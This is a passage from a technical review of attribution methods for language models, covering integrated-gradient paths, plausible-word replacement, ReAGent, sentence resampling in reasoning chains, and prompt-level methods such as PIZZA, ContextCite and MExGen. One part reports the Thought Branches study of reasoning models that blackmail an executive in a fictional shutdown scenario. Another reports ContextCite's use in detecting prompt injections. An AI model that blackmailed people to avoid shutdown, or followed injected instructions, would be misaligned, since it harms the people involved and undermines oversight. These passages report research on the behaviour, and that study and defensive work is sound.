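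Computing time grows with the length of the text. On one Tesla T4 graphics card, SST2 and Rotten Tomatoes took about an hour per model, while 2,000 IMDB reviews took about five days each for BERT and RoBERTa. Using ten points per word instead of 50 reduced comprehensiveness for BERT on SST2 only from 0.392 to 0.373. The straight path reached 0.351 with the same total number of gradients as the ten-point version, so extra computation does not explain the whole improvement.

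### Gains from the path and from the baseline

Enguehard also ran the main comparison with both padding and [MASK] baselines, so we can separate the effects of the two changes. The table shows comprehensiveness averaged over his three classifiers and three datasets.

| Path | Padding | [MASK] |
|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0.194 | 0.386 |
| Discretized (GREEDY) | 0.245 | 0.269 |
| Sequential | 0.393 | 0.413 |

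Compared with the straight path from a padding baseline, changing only the baseline to [MASK] adds 0.192, and changing only the path to the sequential one adds 0.199. Making both changes adds 0.219, so the two improvements overlap almost completely. With the [MASK] baseline, the sequential path adds only 0.027 on average and does worse than the straight path in two of the nine combinations.

The discretized path performs better than the straight one in all nine combinations with padding as the baseline, and worse in all nine with [MASK]. Its original advantage therefore seems to depend on a poor baseline. Enguehard similarly concludes that these results undermine the idea that the discreteness of embeddings is an important source of error. They are the best evidence available on the question, but they cover only sentiment classifiers with closely related designs.

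### Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients

Sinha Roy and Kundu tried to make the discretized path more regular. The original search can choose points that are unevenly spaced and far from the straight line between baseline and word. Their version marks evenly spaced points on that line. It then searches for a real word near each point, using GREEDY or MAXCOUNT, and adjusts that word to fit the monotonic condition. Finally, it adds the midpoints between neighbouring points and sums the gradients as before.

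The tests covered BERT and DistilBERT on the three film-review collections, and BERT on 950 questions from SQuAD. For DistilBERT on SST2, comprehensiveness was 0.389 for the newer method, 0.301 for the older discretized method and 0.248 for the straight path. On SQuAD, where the test masked half the tokens, the scores for the start of the answer were much closer, at 0.742, 0.724 and 0.732 in the same order.

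This comparison changes the baseline as well as the path. The new method starts from [MASK], while the older discretized method starts from padding. The straight path apparently also starts from padding, since its SST2 scores are identical to those Sanyal and Ren reported with padding. Sinha Roy and Kundu did not run their path from padding or the straight path from [MASK], but Enguehard ran the straight and discretized paths from [MASK] on the same kinds of model and dataset.

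| Comprehensiveness from [MASK] | Uniform discretized | Discretized | Straight |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, SST2 | 0.389 | 0.384 | 0.445 |
| BERT, SST2 | 0.293 | 0.287 | 0.345 |
| DistilBERT, IMDB | 0.365 | 0.304 | 0.534 |
| BERT, IMDB | 0.191 | 0.207 | 0.302 |
| DistilBERT, Rotten Tomatoes | 0.273 | 0.273 | 0.341 |
| BERT, Rotten Tomatoes | 0.280 | 0.293 | 0.307 |

The last two columns come from Enguehard's study, and the IMDB samples differ, so small differences are weak evidence. But the straight path does best in every row, and even spacing makes no consistent difference. Most of the reported improvement on sentiment probably comes from the [MASK] baseline.

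Even spacing does help the attributions add up. The median error was between 15% and 31%, compared with 30% to 110% for the older discretized method. Both ranges are far above the 5% limit that Sanyal and Ren used. With 30 points, the older method took twice as long as the straight path, and the new one took six times as long. With ten points, the new method took as long as the straight path with 60 and still scored higher on Rotten Tomatoes, but the difference in baselines affects this result too.

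### Comparisons on other models

Aghababaei and colleagues compared the straight and sequential paths on BERTAgent, their RoBERTa model that scores agency. They used the zero vector as the baseline for both. The sequential path did better only on comprehensiveness, and only for texts of up to about ten tokens. It took 4.66 seconds per text on the shortest tweets, compared with 0.45 for the straight path. They did not test the discretized path, because it requires a lot of computation and had given inconsistent results on RoBERTa. Their findings are closer to Enguehard's results with the [MASK] baseline, where the gap between the paths was small, than to those with the padding baseline, where it was large.

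It is unclear whether following a path is worthwhile for next-word models. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) compared integrated gradients, using 20 points on the straight path, with input × gradient, a simpler method that multiplies each embedding by the gradient at the real sentence. With a zero baseline, integrated gradients reduces to the same formula if it uses only the last point on the path.

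The test used 1,000 passages from each of two datasets. In LAMBADA, the task is to predict the last word of a passage with clues spread over several sentences. IWSLT2017 pairs German text with English translations. The test replaced the highest-rated 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zero vectors and combined the resulting changes in the log-probability of the correct token into a score, where lower is better.

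| Model | LAMBADA, straight path | LAMBADA, input × gradient | Translation, straight path | Translation, input × gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −1.19 | −1.28 | −1.04 | −1.04 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.69 | −1.12 | −0.61 | −0.77 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | −1.71 | −1.72 | −1.36 | −1.35 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | −1.39 | −1.39 | −1.12 | −1.11 |
| Gemma 3 1B | −0.69 | −1.56 | −0.87 | −1.36 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −1.50 | −1.70 | −1.34 | −1.17 |

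The straight path does clearly worse in six of the twelve comparisons, about the same in five and clearly better in one. But on the sentiment classifiers, it had done far better than input × gradient. Steep gradients near the baseline may explain the poor results, since 20 evenly spaced points would sample them badly. However, there is no such loss on the Qwen models, so the cause may differ between designs. Liu and colleagues suggest that the one clear success, Gemma 3 4B on translation, is related to how that family of models alternates between local and global attention.

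*GrAInS* (2025), which uses attributions to steer models, reports the opposite preference. Its attributions were more reliable with integrated gradients than with the plain gradient or SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. This held for language models and for models that also process images. Neither alternative multiplies the gradient by the embedding, so the two findings are compatible.

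Researchers still use the straight path on next-word models. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) has LLaMA and Qwen answer a classification question with a single token, then attributes that token's logit to the prompt. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) starts the path from the end-of-sequence token, which it describes as neutral. *Noiser* (2025) tests the sequential method, among other alternatives, on large language models, but tests neither discretized method. The evidence for using a path that isn't straight therefore still comes from BERT and closely related models.

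## Replacing a word with plausible alternatives

*Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (2021) points out that replacing a word with a blank can leave the model with a text that no longer makes sense. An alternative is to fill the gap with words that could plausibly appear there and average the model's output over them.

Harbecke and Alt (2020), in *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, define a word's score as

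$$r(x_i) = f(x) - \sum_w p(w \mid x_{\setminus i})\, f(x_{\setminus i}, w)$$

Here f(x) is the classifier's probability for a chosen label and x∖i is the text without word i. A language model such as BERT gives p(w | x∖i), the probability that word w fills the gap, where the candidates for w include the original word.

Take the phrase "a great film" and suppose only four words fit the gap. The last column shows the score each word would get if it were the one in the text.

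| Word | Fill-in probability | Classifier's positive score | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "great" | 0.4 | 0.95 | +0.265 |
| "good" | 0.3 | 0.90 | +0.215 |
| "bad" | 0.2 | 0.10 | −0.585 |
| "dull" | 0.1 | 0.15 | −0.535 |

The weighted average of the positive scores is 0.38 + 0.27 + 0.02 + 0.015 = 0.685, so "great" gets a credit of 0.95 − 0.685 = 0.265. Against a blank that scores 0.6, it would get 0.35. The average is higher than the blank's score because the language model gives praise a high probability in this gap, so "great" gets less credit.

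### Experiments on classifiers

Harbecke and Alt worried about classifiers that treat ungrammatical text as negative. With such a classifier, deleting almost any word from "It's a masterpiece" lowers the positive score, so every word seems to matter. Deleting words from a negative review doesn't change the score.

Their main example is the review "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending", which a RoBERTa classifier correctly labels negative. Of the methods they compared, only theirs gave "forced" a high score. BERT's replacements for "forced" included "cold" and "old", which left the negative probability near 1, and "warm" and "beautiful", which cut it below 0.001. The high score therefore comes largely from the positive sentiment that "warm" and "beautiful" add. Deleting "forced" adds no positive sentiment, and the classifier still labels the rest of the sentence negative.

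Across whole datasets, the correlation between the new scores and those from deletion averaged 0.60 for inference between sentences, 0.52 for sentiment and 0.25 for judging grammar. The low correlation for grammar makes sense, because deleting a word can itself make a sentence ungrammatical. These results show that the choice of replacement matters, but they don't show which choice is better, and Harbecke and Alt acknowledge that no general test of explanations exists.

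Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, developed almost the same method but compared log odds instead of probabilities:

$$a_i = \log_2 \frac{f(x)}{1 - f(x)} - \log_2 \frac{m_i}{1 - m_i}$$

where m_i is the average over replacements. In the example, "great" scores 3.1 with the average and 3.7 with the blank. To save time, they ignored words with a fill-in probability below 0.00001 and rescaled the rest. This left an average of 791 candidates per gap out of 30,522, and the scores had a correlation of 0.9999 with the full calculation. A 20-word sentence still needs about 16,000 runs of the classifier, whereas deletion needs about 20.

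One of their examples shows how a blank can mislead. A classifier gives "It's also, clearly, great fun" a positive score of 0.979. Replacing the second comma with a padding token lowers this to 0.890, a drop of 2.5 in log odds, so the comma looks important. Replacing the comma with "a" gives 0.977. Replacing it with "not" would lower the score to 0.457, but BERT gives "not" a probability of only 0.002, so that replacement hardly affects the average.

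Across 500 explanations of film reviews, words that people had tagged as neutral scored an average of 0.053 with this method and 0.175 with padding. Comparing a word with its alternatives can also show its role. In one negative review, "bit" softened "disappointing". Only this method scored "bit" as weakening the negative label, because likely alternatives such as "very" would have strengthened that label.

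In their main quantitative test, Kim and colleagues replaced the highest-scoring words in 700 reviews with words sampled from BERT and measured how quickly the prediction fell. The area under the resulting curve (lower is better) was 0.497 for their method, 0.517 for the unknown-word token and 0.528 for padding.

The explanation now depends on a second model as well as the classifier. When Kim and colleagues trained BERT further on film reviews, without changing the classifier, the score for "film" in one example fell from 0.256 to 0.007, and the score for "movie" fell from 0.631 to 0.321. They consider the new scores more reasonable because neither word should affect sentiment, but a classifier may well use words that it shouldn't. A simpler reason for the drop is that a model trained on film reviews assigns a higher probability to "film" and "movie", so replacing them changes less.

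### Comparison with deletion

Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, reproduced these results and added a comparison with deleting the word, which Kim and colleagues had left out. They ran two versions of the test, in which a lower result is better. One version deletes the highest-scoring words, and the other replaces them using BERT.

| Dataset | How the test removes words | Input marginalisation | Deletion |
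|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Deletes them | 0.473 | 0.424 |
| Film reviews | Replaces them using BERT | 0.492 | 0.507 |
| Sentence inference | Deletes them | 0.391 | 0.251 |
| Sentence inference | Replaces them using BERT | 0.282 | 0.333 |

Each method wins when the test removes words the same way the method does, so the original result is weak evidence that plausible replacements give better explanations.

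Pham and colleagues then removed the highest-scoring words from the training reviews and trained new classifiers on what was left, so that the altered text would be familiar to them. If the scores had identified the useful words, the new classifiers should do badly. With 10% of words deleted, accuracy was 74.6% for deletion scores, 76.2% for input marginalisation and 89.2% for random choices. The gap between deletion and input marginalisation was the only significant one in six such comparisons (p = 0.037), so it could easily be chance. Both methods find useful words, and neither is clearly better.

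One reason is that deleting a single word lowered the classifiers' accuracy by only 1 to 5 percentage points, so a better replacement could recover little. LIME, an older method, repeatedly removes about half of the words at random and estimates each word's effect from the results. These larger deletions lowered accuracy by 16 to 26 points.

Replacing the words LIME removes with BERT's top choices improved LIME's word scores in every retraining test. With 30% of words deleted, the retrained classifiers' accuracy fell to 70.8%, compared with 77.5% for ordinary LIME. The new scores did not agree better with the words people had highlighted, but those highlights show which words ought to matter, which may differ from the words the classifier used. Plausible replacements therefore seem most useful when many words are removed at once.

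### Words that their neighbours predict

Input marginalisation has a deeper problem with predictable words. If p is the fill-in probability of the original word and f̄ is the average output for all the other candidates, Harbecke and Alt's formula becomes

$$r(x_i) = (1 - p)\,\big(f(x) - \bar f\,\big)$$

The first factor depends only on the language model. Suppose a classifier identifies articles about the American north-east and relies heavily on "York" in "New York". It outputs 0.9 with "York" and an average of 0.1 with other words in its place. If the language model gives "York" a probability of 0.98, the word's score is 0.02 × 0.8 = 0.016. If the classifier ignored "York", the score would be zero, which is only slightly lower.

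Pham and colleagues found that this is common. BERT's first choice was the original word in 49% of cases for film reviews, 59% for sentence inference and 65% for a reading task with long passages. When BERT was right, its average confidence was between 0.81 and 0.86, which limits the score of a typical word of this kind to about 0.19. (The limit applies to differences in probability. Log odds can exceed it when the classifier is almost certain, but they also shrink to zero as p approaches 1.)

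In one example, "hot", "air" and "balloons" each had a fill-in probability above 0.96, because each word is easy to guess from the other two. Their scores were close to zero, and stayed there when Pham and colleagues replaced the classifier's final layer with random numbers three times. Because these scores didn't change when the classifier did, they cannot be a good guide to how it works.

Some researchers would say that a low score is correct for what it measures. Harbecke and Alt interpret their score as the value of the information that a word adds. A reader who sees "New" and the rest of the sentence can already guess "York", so seeing the word adds almost nothing. Zhao and Shan (2024) report in *ReAGent* that Cífka and Liutkus interpret their scores similarly, as the new information a token adds to its context and not as its importance. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language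 Models* (2026) argues more generally that an attribution score has no meaning until one knows what it is supposed to explain.

This defence is sound, but it limits the method's uses. An auditor who wants to know whether a classifier relies on place names needs to know how "York" affects the classifier, however easy the word is to guess. The scores can also mislead someone who does want to measure information. If "New" and "York" can each be guessed from the other, like "doctor" and "patient" earlier, both score close to zero, even though the full name is very informative.

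Replacing the whole phrase solves this. If the language model assigns "New York" a probability of only 5%, and the average output with other names is 0.1, the phrase scores 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76. Kim and colleagues give a formula for replacing several words together, and Pham and colleagues also suggest working with phrases. But 791 candidates for each of two words make more than 600,000 pairs, so in practice one would have to sample them.

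Another remedy is to leave the original word out of the average. Pham and colleagues object that the remaining candidates have almost no probability, so the text would become implausible again. The objection is convincing for "hot air balloons", where BERT's second choice for "hot" was "compressed", with a probability of 0.0001. It is less convincing for "New York", because "New Jersey" can be improbable in a particular sentence and still be natural English.

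Natural replacements can also be too mild to reveal anything. *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers* (McAleese and Keane, 2024) compared five methods for finding a small edit that changes a BERT classifier's output. Methods that used large language models wrote the most natural edits, but these often failed to change the output. Older methods that swap words using the classifier's internals changed it more often.

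### Replacements for next-word models

Plausible replacements are attractive for next-word models, which have no trained blank. (A diffusion model with a trained [MASK], such as the one Madsen and colleagues describe, has less need of them.) Zhao and Shan's method, ReAGent, scores the tokens of a prompt by their effect on the next token:

1. Give every token in the prompt a random score.
2. Choose 30% of the tokens at random and replace them with RoBERTa's predictions.
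3. Measure how far the probability of the original next token falls.
4. Raise the scores of the replaced tokens according to the size of the fall, and lower the others by the same amount. If the probability rises instead, do the reverse.
5. Repeat until replacing the 70% of tokens with the lowest scores still leaves the original next token among the model's top three.

ReAGent's final scores are an average over three runs. It needs only the model's output probabilities, so it also works on models whose internals are private.

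Zhao and Shan tested ReAGent on six models with between 350 million and 6.7 billion parameters, using three datasets. In one prompt, a traveller arrives in Tennessee and stays in a favourite city, and the model predicts "Nashville". ReAGent gave high scores to "Tennessee" and "city", while integrated gradients also assigned importance to an irrelevant sentence about a phone call. They measured faithfulness by randomly setting parts of each token's embedding to zero, with a probability that depended on the token's score. ReAGent beat seven other methods in 17 of 18 averages, although these averages cover the same results twice, once by dataset and once by model.

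This is good evidence for ReAGent as a whole but not for its plausible replacements. When Zhao and Shan used random tokens instead of RoBERTa's predictions, the comprehensiveness score was higher on all six models. On the smallest GPT-2 model they tested, it was 5.58 with random tokens and 2.27 with RoBERTa's. Random tokens also did better on sufficiency for four of the six models. But random tokens needed an average of 3,126 to 4,878 rounds, compared with 108 to 364 for RoBERTa's predictions. The extra rounds may themselves have improved the scores, so the clearest benefit of plausible words here is speed.

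Not all newer methods follow this approach. *DeltaTrace* (2026), which explains the answers of reasoning models, returns to a fixed blank, replacing each prompt token it studies with an end-of-sequence token.

### Replacing whole sentences of reasoning

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) measured the importance of each sentence in such a chain by letting the model under study write a different one, so the method does not need a second model to supply the replacement.

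They cut the text just before a sentence S and had the model continue to a final answer 100 times. They compared these answers with those from 100 continuations that kept S. If the new sentence T means much the same as S, the comparison reveals little, so they kept only replacements with a different meaning:

$$\text{importance}(S) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(\text{answer} \mid T \not\approx S)\;\Vert\;p(\text{answer} \mid S)\,\big]$$

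D_KL is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here between the two distributions of answers. Two sentences count as similar if their embeddings, computed with a small model, have a cosine similarity above 0.8, the median in the data. Pham and colleagues rejected this remedy for single words. It works better here because a model can often take several sensible next steps. But some sentences are still almost fully determined by the preceding text, and Bogdan and colleagues warn that the estimates become unreliable when fewer than about ten of the 100 replacements differ in meaning.

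The experiments used a distilled version of DeepSeek R1 with 14 billion parameters and ten mathematics problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. Each problem had one correct and one incorrect chain of thought, and the chains averaged 144 sentences. Sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt were more important than those that recalled facts or did calculations. An eight-billion-parameter model gave similar results.

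One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasoned that five digits of four bits each make 20 bits, which is wrong because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three. In sentence 13 it decided to convert the number to decimal, and the chance of reaching the correct answer, 19, rose sharply. An older test, which interrupts the model after each sentence and forces an answer, misses this step because the model has not yet done the calculation.

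As with "York", a low score for a calculation does not show that it is unimportant. Once the plan is set, the calculation may be the only sensible continuation, and the answer may still depend on it. The method finds where the reasoning could have gone another way, so it can miss steps that the answer needs.

A model can also restore a replaced sentence's content later in its reasoning. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore resampled repeatedly until the content did not return, and counted the attempts. They measured importance using only continuations in which nothing similar reappeared. They applied this method to a fictional scenario in which an AI assistant, about to be shut down, can blackmail an executive. For each of four reasoning models, they used 20 chains that ended in blackmail.

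Sentences about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four attempts to remove them, and their removal barely changed the outcome, with a divergence of 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences in which the model planned the blackmail had a larger effect. The simpler measure from *Thought Anchors* had shown little difference between sentence types, so accounting for repetition changed the result. Macar and colleagues say this is not definitive evidence that self-preservation plays no role, because a model's internal reasons may not appear in its text.

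They also compared resampled sentences, which the model might have written itself, with handwritten ones and ones taken from other chains. To discourage blackmail, for example, they inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concerns. Handwritten and borrowed sentences had little effect on the final decision, while resampled ones sometimes eliminated blackmail entirely. The immediate effects differed less, with 67.4% of resampled sentences changing the model's plan in the blackmail scenario, compared with 64.7% of handwritten ones. The resampled sentences may also have contained details that fitted the situation better, so plausibility may not explain the whole difference.

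The main obstacle is the amount of computation required. At 100 continuations per sentence, a chain of 144 sentences needs about 14,400, many of them thousands of tokens long, and repeated resampling adds more. Macar and colleagues consider the method better suited to studying saved chains than to monitoring a model as it runs.

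## Attributions for long prompts and generated answers

Attribution also takes a lot of computation when the prompt is long. A chatbot may receive several documents totalling thousands of tokens and write a paragraph in reply. Removing one token at a time from a 5,000-token prompt takes 5,000 runs of the model, and most of them provide little information because one missing token rarely changes the reply much. Researchers also have to decide how to measure a change in the output, since it is a text instead of a label.

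### Units, replacements and scores

The unit to remove can be a token, a word, a phrase, a sentence or a whole document. Most methods for long prompts delete it. Deleting a sentence usually leaves grammatical text, so there is less need for the plausible replacements researchers use for single words. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, tried filling gaps with BERT's predictions and found no measurable benefit over a fixed replacement such as an empty string.

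To score the change, one can keep the original answer y and measure how probable it remains when the model receives a shortened prompt x:

$$S(x) = \frac{1}{\ell} \sum_{t=1}^{\ell} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Here ℓ is the number of tokens in the answer. This takes one forward pass per shortened prompt, because the model generates no new text. If a company offers access only to a model's text output, the researcher has to generate a new answer for each shortened prompt and compare its meaning with the original, usually through embeddings.

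Average log-probability and similarity scores can both mislead. Suppose that removing a sentence lowers the probability of one crucial name from 0.9 to 0.01 in a 100-token answer and changes nothing else. The average log-probability falls by 0.045. Removing an instruction about style might make every token 5% less probable, which lowers the average by 0.051, so the instruction looks more important than the sentence that supplied the name. In an illustration of the similarity score by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, the original answer is "She was born and raised in Houston", and the new answer "She was born in Houston" gets a similarity of only 0.4, although it answers the question equally well.

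Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared the probability score with five similarity measures on news summaries. The rank correlations between the resulting attributions were only 0.43 to 0.58. They recommend using probabilities where available, because attributions based on probabilities also did well when the test used other measures.

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2024) reached the opposite conclusion in *PromptExp*. They had Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 classify the sentiment of sentences, then replaced the highest-scoring words in the prompt with random ones. Replacing the words with the highest similarity scores changed the label in 68% of cases for Llama 2 and 70% for GPT-3.5, compared with 60% and 63% for probability scores.

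The GPT-3.5 result is hard to interpret because OpenAI's interface provided only the 20 most likely tokens at each step. When a token of the original answer wasn't among them, Dong and colleagues set its log-probability to zero, which means a probability of 1. A removal that made the original answer very unlikely was therefore counted as making it certain. This scoring doesn't explain the similar gap on Llama 2, where they had the probability of every token.

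### Splitting only the chunks that matter

In 2024, Leap Laboratories' *Why did ChatGPT say that?* introduced PIZZA, an open-source library that computes attributions for any language model, including closed ones. It can remove or replace tokens one by one, but it also offers hierarchical perturbation, which works like a binary search:

1. Divide the prompt into large, overlapping chunks.
2. Remove or replace each chunk in turn and measure how much the answer changes.
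3. Split the chunks whose scores exceed a threshold into smaller ones, and leave the others alone.
4. Repeat until the important chunks are single tokens.

The saving depends on how much of the prompt matters. The table shows how many runs are needed, beyond the one on the full prompt, for a 1,000-token prompt with one important passage. It assumes that every token in the passage matters, that the passage fits exactly into one chunk and that each split halves a chunk. The last column assumes that overlaps double the number of chunks.

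| Length of the important passage | Token by token | Hierarchical, no overlap | Hierarchical, with overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 tokens | 1,000 | 28 | 56 |
| 31 tokens | 1,000 | 70 | 140 |
| 125 tokens | 1,000 | 254 | 508 |
| The whole prompt | 1,000 | 1,998 | 3,996 |

For the 31-token passage, the search takes five rounds of two runs each to find the passage and another 60 runs to separate its tokens. The last row agrees with Leap Laboratories' own estimate that the worst case takes about four runs per prompt token. Scattered words also take more runs than a single passage, because the search has to follow many branches. Fifty important tokens spread evenly through the prompt would take more than 500 runs even without overlap.

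PIZZA's default threshold is the mid-range, halfway between the lowest and highest scores. If the scores run from 0 to 1, the search never splits a chunk that scores 0.4, so it doesn't show which words in that chunk mattered. Repetition is a more serious problem. If a prompt states the same fact near the beginning and near the end, the model can still answer with either half removed, so both halves may score close to zero. The search could then split some other chunk and never reach the fact.

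Leap Laboratories' example is a puzzle that GPT-3.5 got wrong. Mary puts an apple in a box labelled "pencils", John enters the room, and the model has to answer in one word what John thinks is in the box. "Apple" scored 0.36, "word" in the request for a one-word answer scored 0.31, and each token of "pencils" scored 0.09. Changing that request improved the answer. This is a useful check on the attribution, but one successful edit doesn't show that the request caused the original mistake.

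PIZZA uses GPT-2's tokens and embeddings because its developers can't access those of closed models, and they warn that this could hide important details. GPT-2 splits "pencils" into "pen", "cil" and "s". Removing "cil" leaves "pens", so the score for "cil" measures the effect of changing one label to another rather than of losing part of a word. Removing whole words avoids this and takes about 25% fewer runs. Leap Laboratories published no benchmark results with the library and invited others to run benchmarks.

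### Random removals of sentences

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, keep one size of unit, usually the sentence, but remove many sentences at once. Their method describes each shortened prompt by a vector v with a 1 for every sentence kept and a 0 for every sentence removed. Each sentence has an even chance of removal. The method measures the probability f(v) of the original answer, then fits a linear model to its log-odds:

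$$\min_{w,b} \; \sum_i \left( \log \frac{f(v_i)}{1 - f(v_i)} - b - w \cdot v_i \right)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert_1$$

The weight w_j is the attribution for sentence j. The last term, known as LASSO, pushes most weights to exactly zero. Without it, 32 shortened prompts could not determine the weights of 98 sentences. The 32 prompts were enough in one example about the weather in Antarctica because only two of the 98 sentences had a large effect.

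Removing many sentences at once can reveal the importance of repeated information. Suppose that sentences A and B state the same fact, and the log-odds of the answer are 3 if at least one is present and −3 if both are missing. Removing either alone changes nothing. But if each sentence is removed at random half the time, the log-odds average 3 when A is present and 0 when A is absent, so the linear model gives A a weight of 3 before any shrinkage, and B the same. These weights correctly show that both sentences matter, but wrongly predict that removing just one would lower the log-odds by 3.

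Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on questions about whole Wikipedia articles, questions that require facts from several documents, and news summaries. They used up to 1,000 examples of each, with Llama 3 8B and the smaller Phi-3-mini. They compared ContextCite with methods that remove one sentence at a time, add up the model's attention to each sentence, measure gradients, or compare each sentence's meaning with the answer's.

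With only 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat all of these at finding sentences whose removal makes the answer less likely. One-at-a-time removal is by definition the best method for finding the single most important sentence, but it needs one run per sentence, and the Wikipedia articles averaged 166 sentences. Attention came close to ContextCite on Llama but did badly on Phi-3-mini. *AttriBoT* (2024) reduces the computation needed for one-at-a-time removal by working from large units to small ones or by using a smaller model to discard unimportant text first.

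ContextCite can also explain one statement in a longer answer. It measures the probability of that statement with the preceding part of the answer held fixed, so a crucial name is not diluted among many other tokens. But if the answer has already mentioned Houston, the model can repeat the name from there, and the prompt sentence that supplied it may look unimportant to the later statement.

ContextCite looks for text that caused a statement, whether or not the text supports it. This is useful for finding prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a document to change a chatbot's answer. In tests with handwritten and optimised injections, it ranked the injected text first more than 95% of the time. Two of the test sets were small, with 20 handwritten and 22 optimised examples for Phi-3-mini.

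In one of the exceptions, Phi-3-mini refused to summarise an article about Tupper Lake, New York, and ContextCite attributed the refusal to a sentence about a protester who set himself on fire instead of the injected text. That attribution was probably right, because the model refused to discuss the sentence even without the injection.

### Refining sentences into phrases

MExGen, the method of Monteiro Paes and colleagues, scores every sentence, then splits the most important ones into phrases or words and scores the resulting mixture of units. In some tests it split up to three sentences, if they scored at least two thirds of the way from the lowest score to the highest. With larger models it split the highest-scoring quarter of the sentences in news articles, and only the top sentence in the shorter passages used for questions.

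The researchers tried three ways of scoring units. Leave-one-out (LOO) removes one unit at a time. C-LIME fits a linear model to random removals, as ContextCite does, but removes at most two or three units at once. L-SHAP averages the effect of removing a unit over different combinations of its neighbours. C-LIME and L-SHAP keep the shortened text close to the original, but in a long article they would rarely remove both copies of a repeated fact.

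Refinement doesn't always reduce the number of runs. Suppose an article has 32 sentences of five phrases each, and MExGen splits eight of the sentences. LOO needs 32 runs for the sentences and 64 for the mixed units, 96 in total, compared with 160 for removing every phrase in turn. With larger models, however, C-LIME used as many runs in the second stage as the whole article has phrases, which would bring the total in this example to 192. In that case, refinement mainly provides repeated measurements of fewer units.

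The table shows how far the model's score for its original answer fell as the researchers removed the highest-ranked text, up to 20% of the tokens. Higher figures are better, but they are comparable only within a row. PartitionSHAP, an existing tool that scores spans of tokens, had at least as many runs as MExGen.

| Model and task | C-LIME | L-SHAP | LOO | PartitionSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBART, short news summaries (XSUM) | 13.6 | 13.8 | 13.1 | 9.4 |
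| Flan-UL2, news summaries (CNN/Daily Mail) | 32.1 | 32.0 | 32.1 | 33.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, news summaries (CNN/Daily Mail) | 26.4 | 26.3 | 26.1 | 22.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, questions (SQuAD) | 56.4 | 57.0 | 54.9 | 38.5 |

MExGen beat PartitionSHAP on seven of the eight combinations tested; the exception is in the second row. LOO is simple and came close to the other two versions, so a researcher with a limited budget loses little by using it. The comparison did not include ContextCite.

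Monteiro Paes and colleagues also asked two models to rank the numbered parts of an article by their importance to the summary. These rankings did worse than MExGen's in every test. On XSUM with the eight-billion-parameter Granite 3.3, MExGen had a probability score of 18.9, compared with 9.5 for the model's own ranking. On CNN/Daily Mail with DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, the similarity scores were closer, at 14.1 for MExGen and 13.5 for the model's ranking. Asking the model takes a single run, so it might be good enough for a first look at a large model.

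### Parts that matter together

Another approach searches directly for a set of words that matter jointly. In *JoPA*, Chang, Cao and colleagues (2025) published under a new name the XPrompt search described earlier. They expect that removing words one at a time from their prompt about a doctor and his patient would rank "his" highest.

A 1,000-token prompt has more than 166 million possible sets of three tokens, so JoPA can try only a tiny fraction of them. It also needs a gradient, so it can't be used on closed models. The researcher has to fix the size of the set in advance, so if three words matter and the chosen size is five, the set will still contain five. JoPA doesn't give the words in the set separate scores.

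Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner (2026), in *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance*, fit a linear model that can include interactions between parts of a prompt. In the earlier example of a repeated fact, let A and B equal 1 when their sentences are present. The log-odds are then exactly

$$-3 + 6A + 6B - 6AB$$

The last term records that the second copy adds nothing once the first is present.

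They applied the framework to the question "3+2=". Each prompt started with one of seven instructions or none, followed by any combination of ten worked examples, five correct and five incorrect, and then the question. They ran all 8,192 prompts through both Mistral-7B and GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, and based the score on the probability that the next token was "5".

The separate effects of the prompt's parts explained 72% of the variation for Mistral and 77% for GPT-OSS. The experiment covered every combination of parts and measured a probability rather than a randomly sampled answer, so most of the rest must come from interactions between parts. An additive heatmap would therefore miss about a quarter of the variation, even on a simple sum. Incorrect examples made both models worse, but correct ones did not always help.

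Testing every combination is practical only when there are few optional parts, since each one doubles the number of prompts. The framework is therefore better suited to deciding which instructions and examples to keep in a template than to finding which parts of a long document influenced an answer.

### How people read the results

A heatmap colours each part of a prompt by its attribution. Dong and colleagues asked ten software developers to rate how reasonable word-level heatmaps for Llama 2 were, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rating was 4.2, but the heatmap for a 33-word mathematics prompt averaged 3.5. One developer said long prompts were difficult to interpret because they contained so many tokens. If a heatmap of 33 words can be hard to interpret, colouring every word of a long document is unlikely to help much.

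The developers also saw four sentences whose sentiment Llama 2 had misclassified. In 27 of 40 ratings, they agreed that the heatmap helped them understand the mistake. For "It is a fun movie, but I do not like it", which the model labelled positive, the heatmap emphasised "fun movie". This explanation is plausible, which may be why the developers liked it. They rated only PromptExp's heatmaps, so the study doesn't show whether they would have rejected a plausible but wrong one.

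Monteiro Paes and colleagues ran a larger study in which 88 machine-learning practitioners compared pairs of heatmaps for DistilBART's news summaries. When asked which heatmap better explained how the model wrote the summary, 57% chose the one based on similarity and 35% chose the one based on the probability of the original summary. The practitioners also rated C-LIME significantly higher than L-SHAP, although the two had done almost equally well in the automated test.

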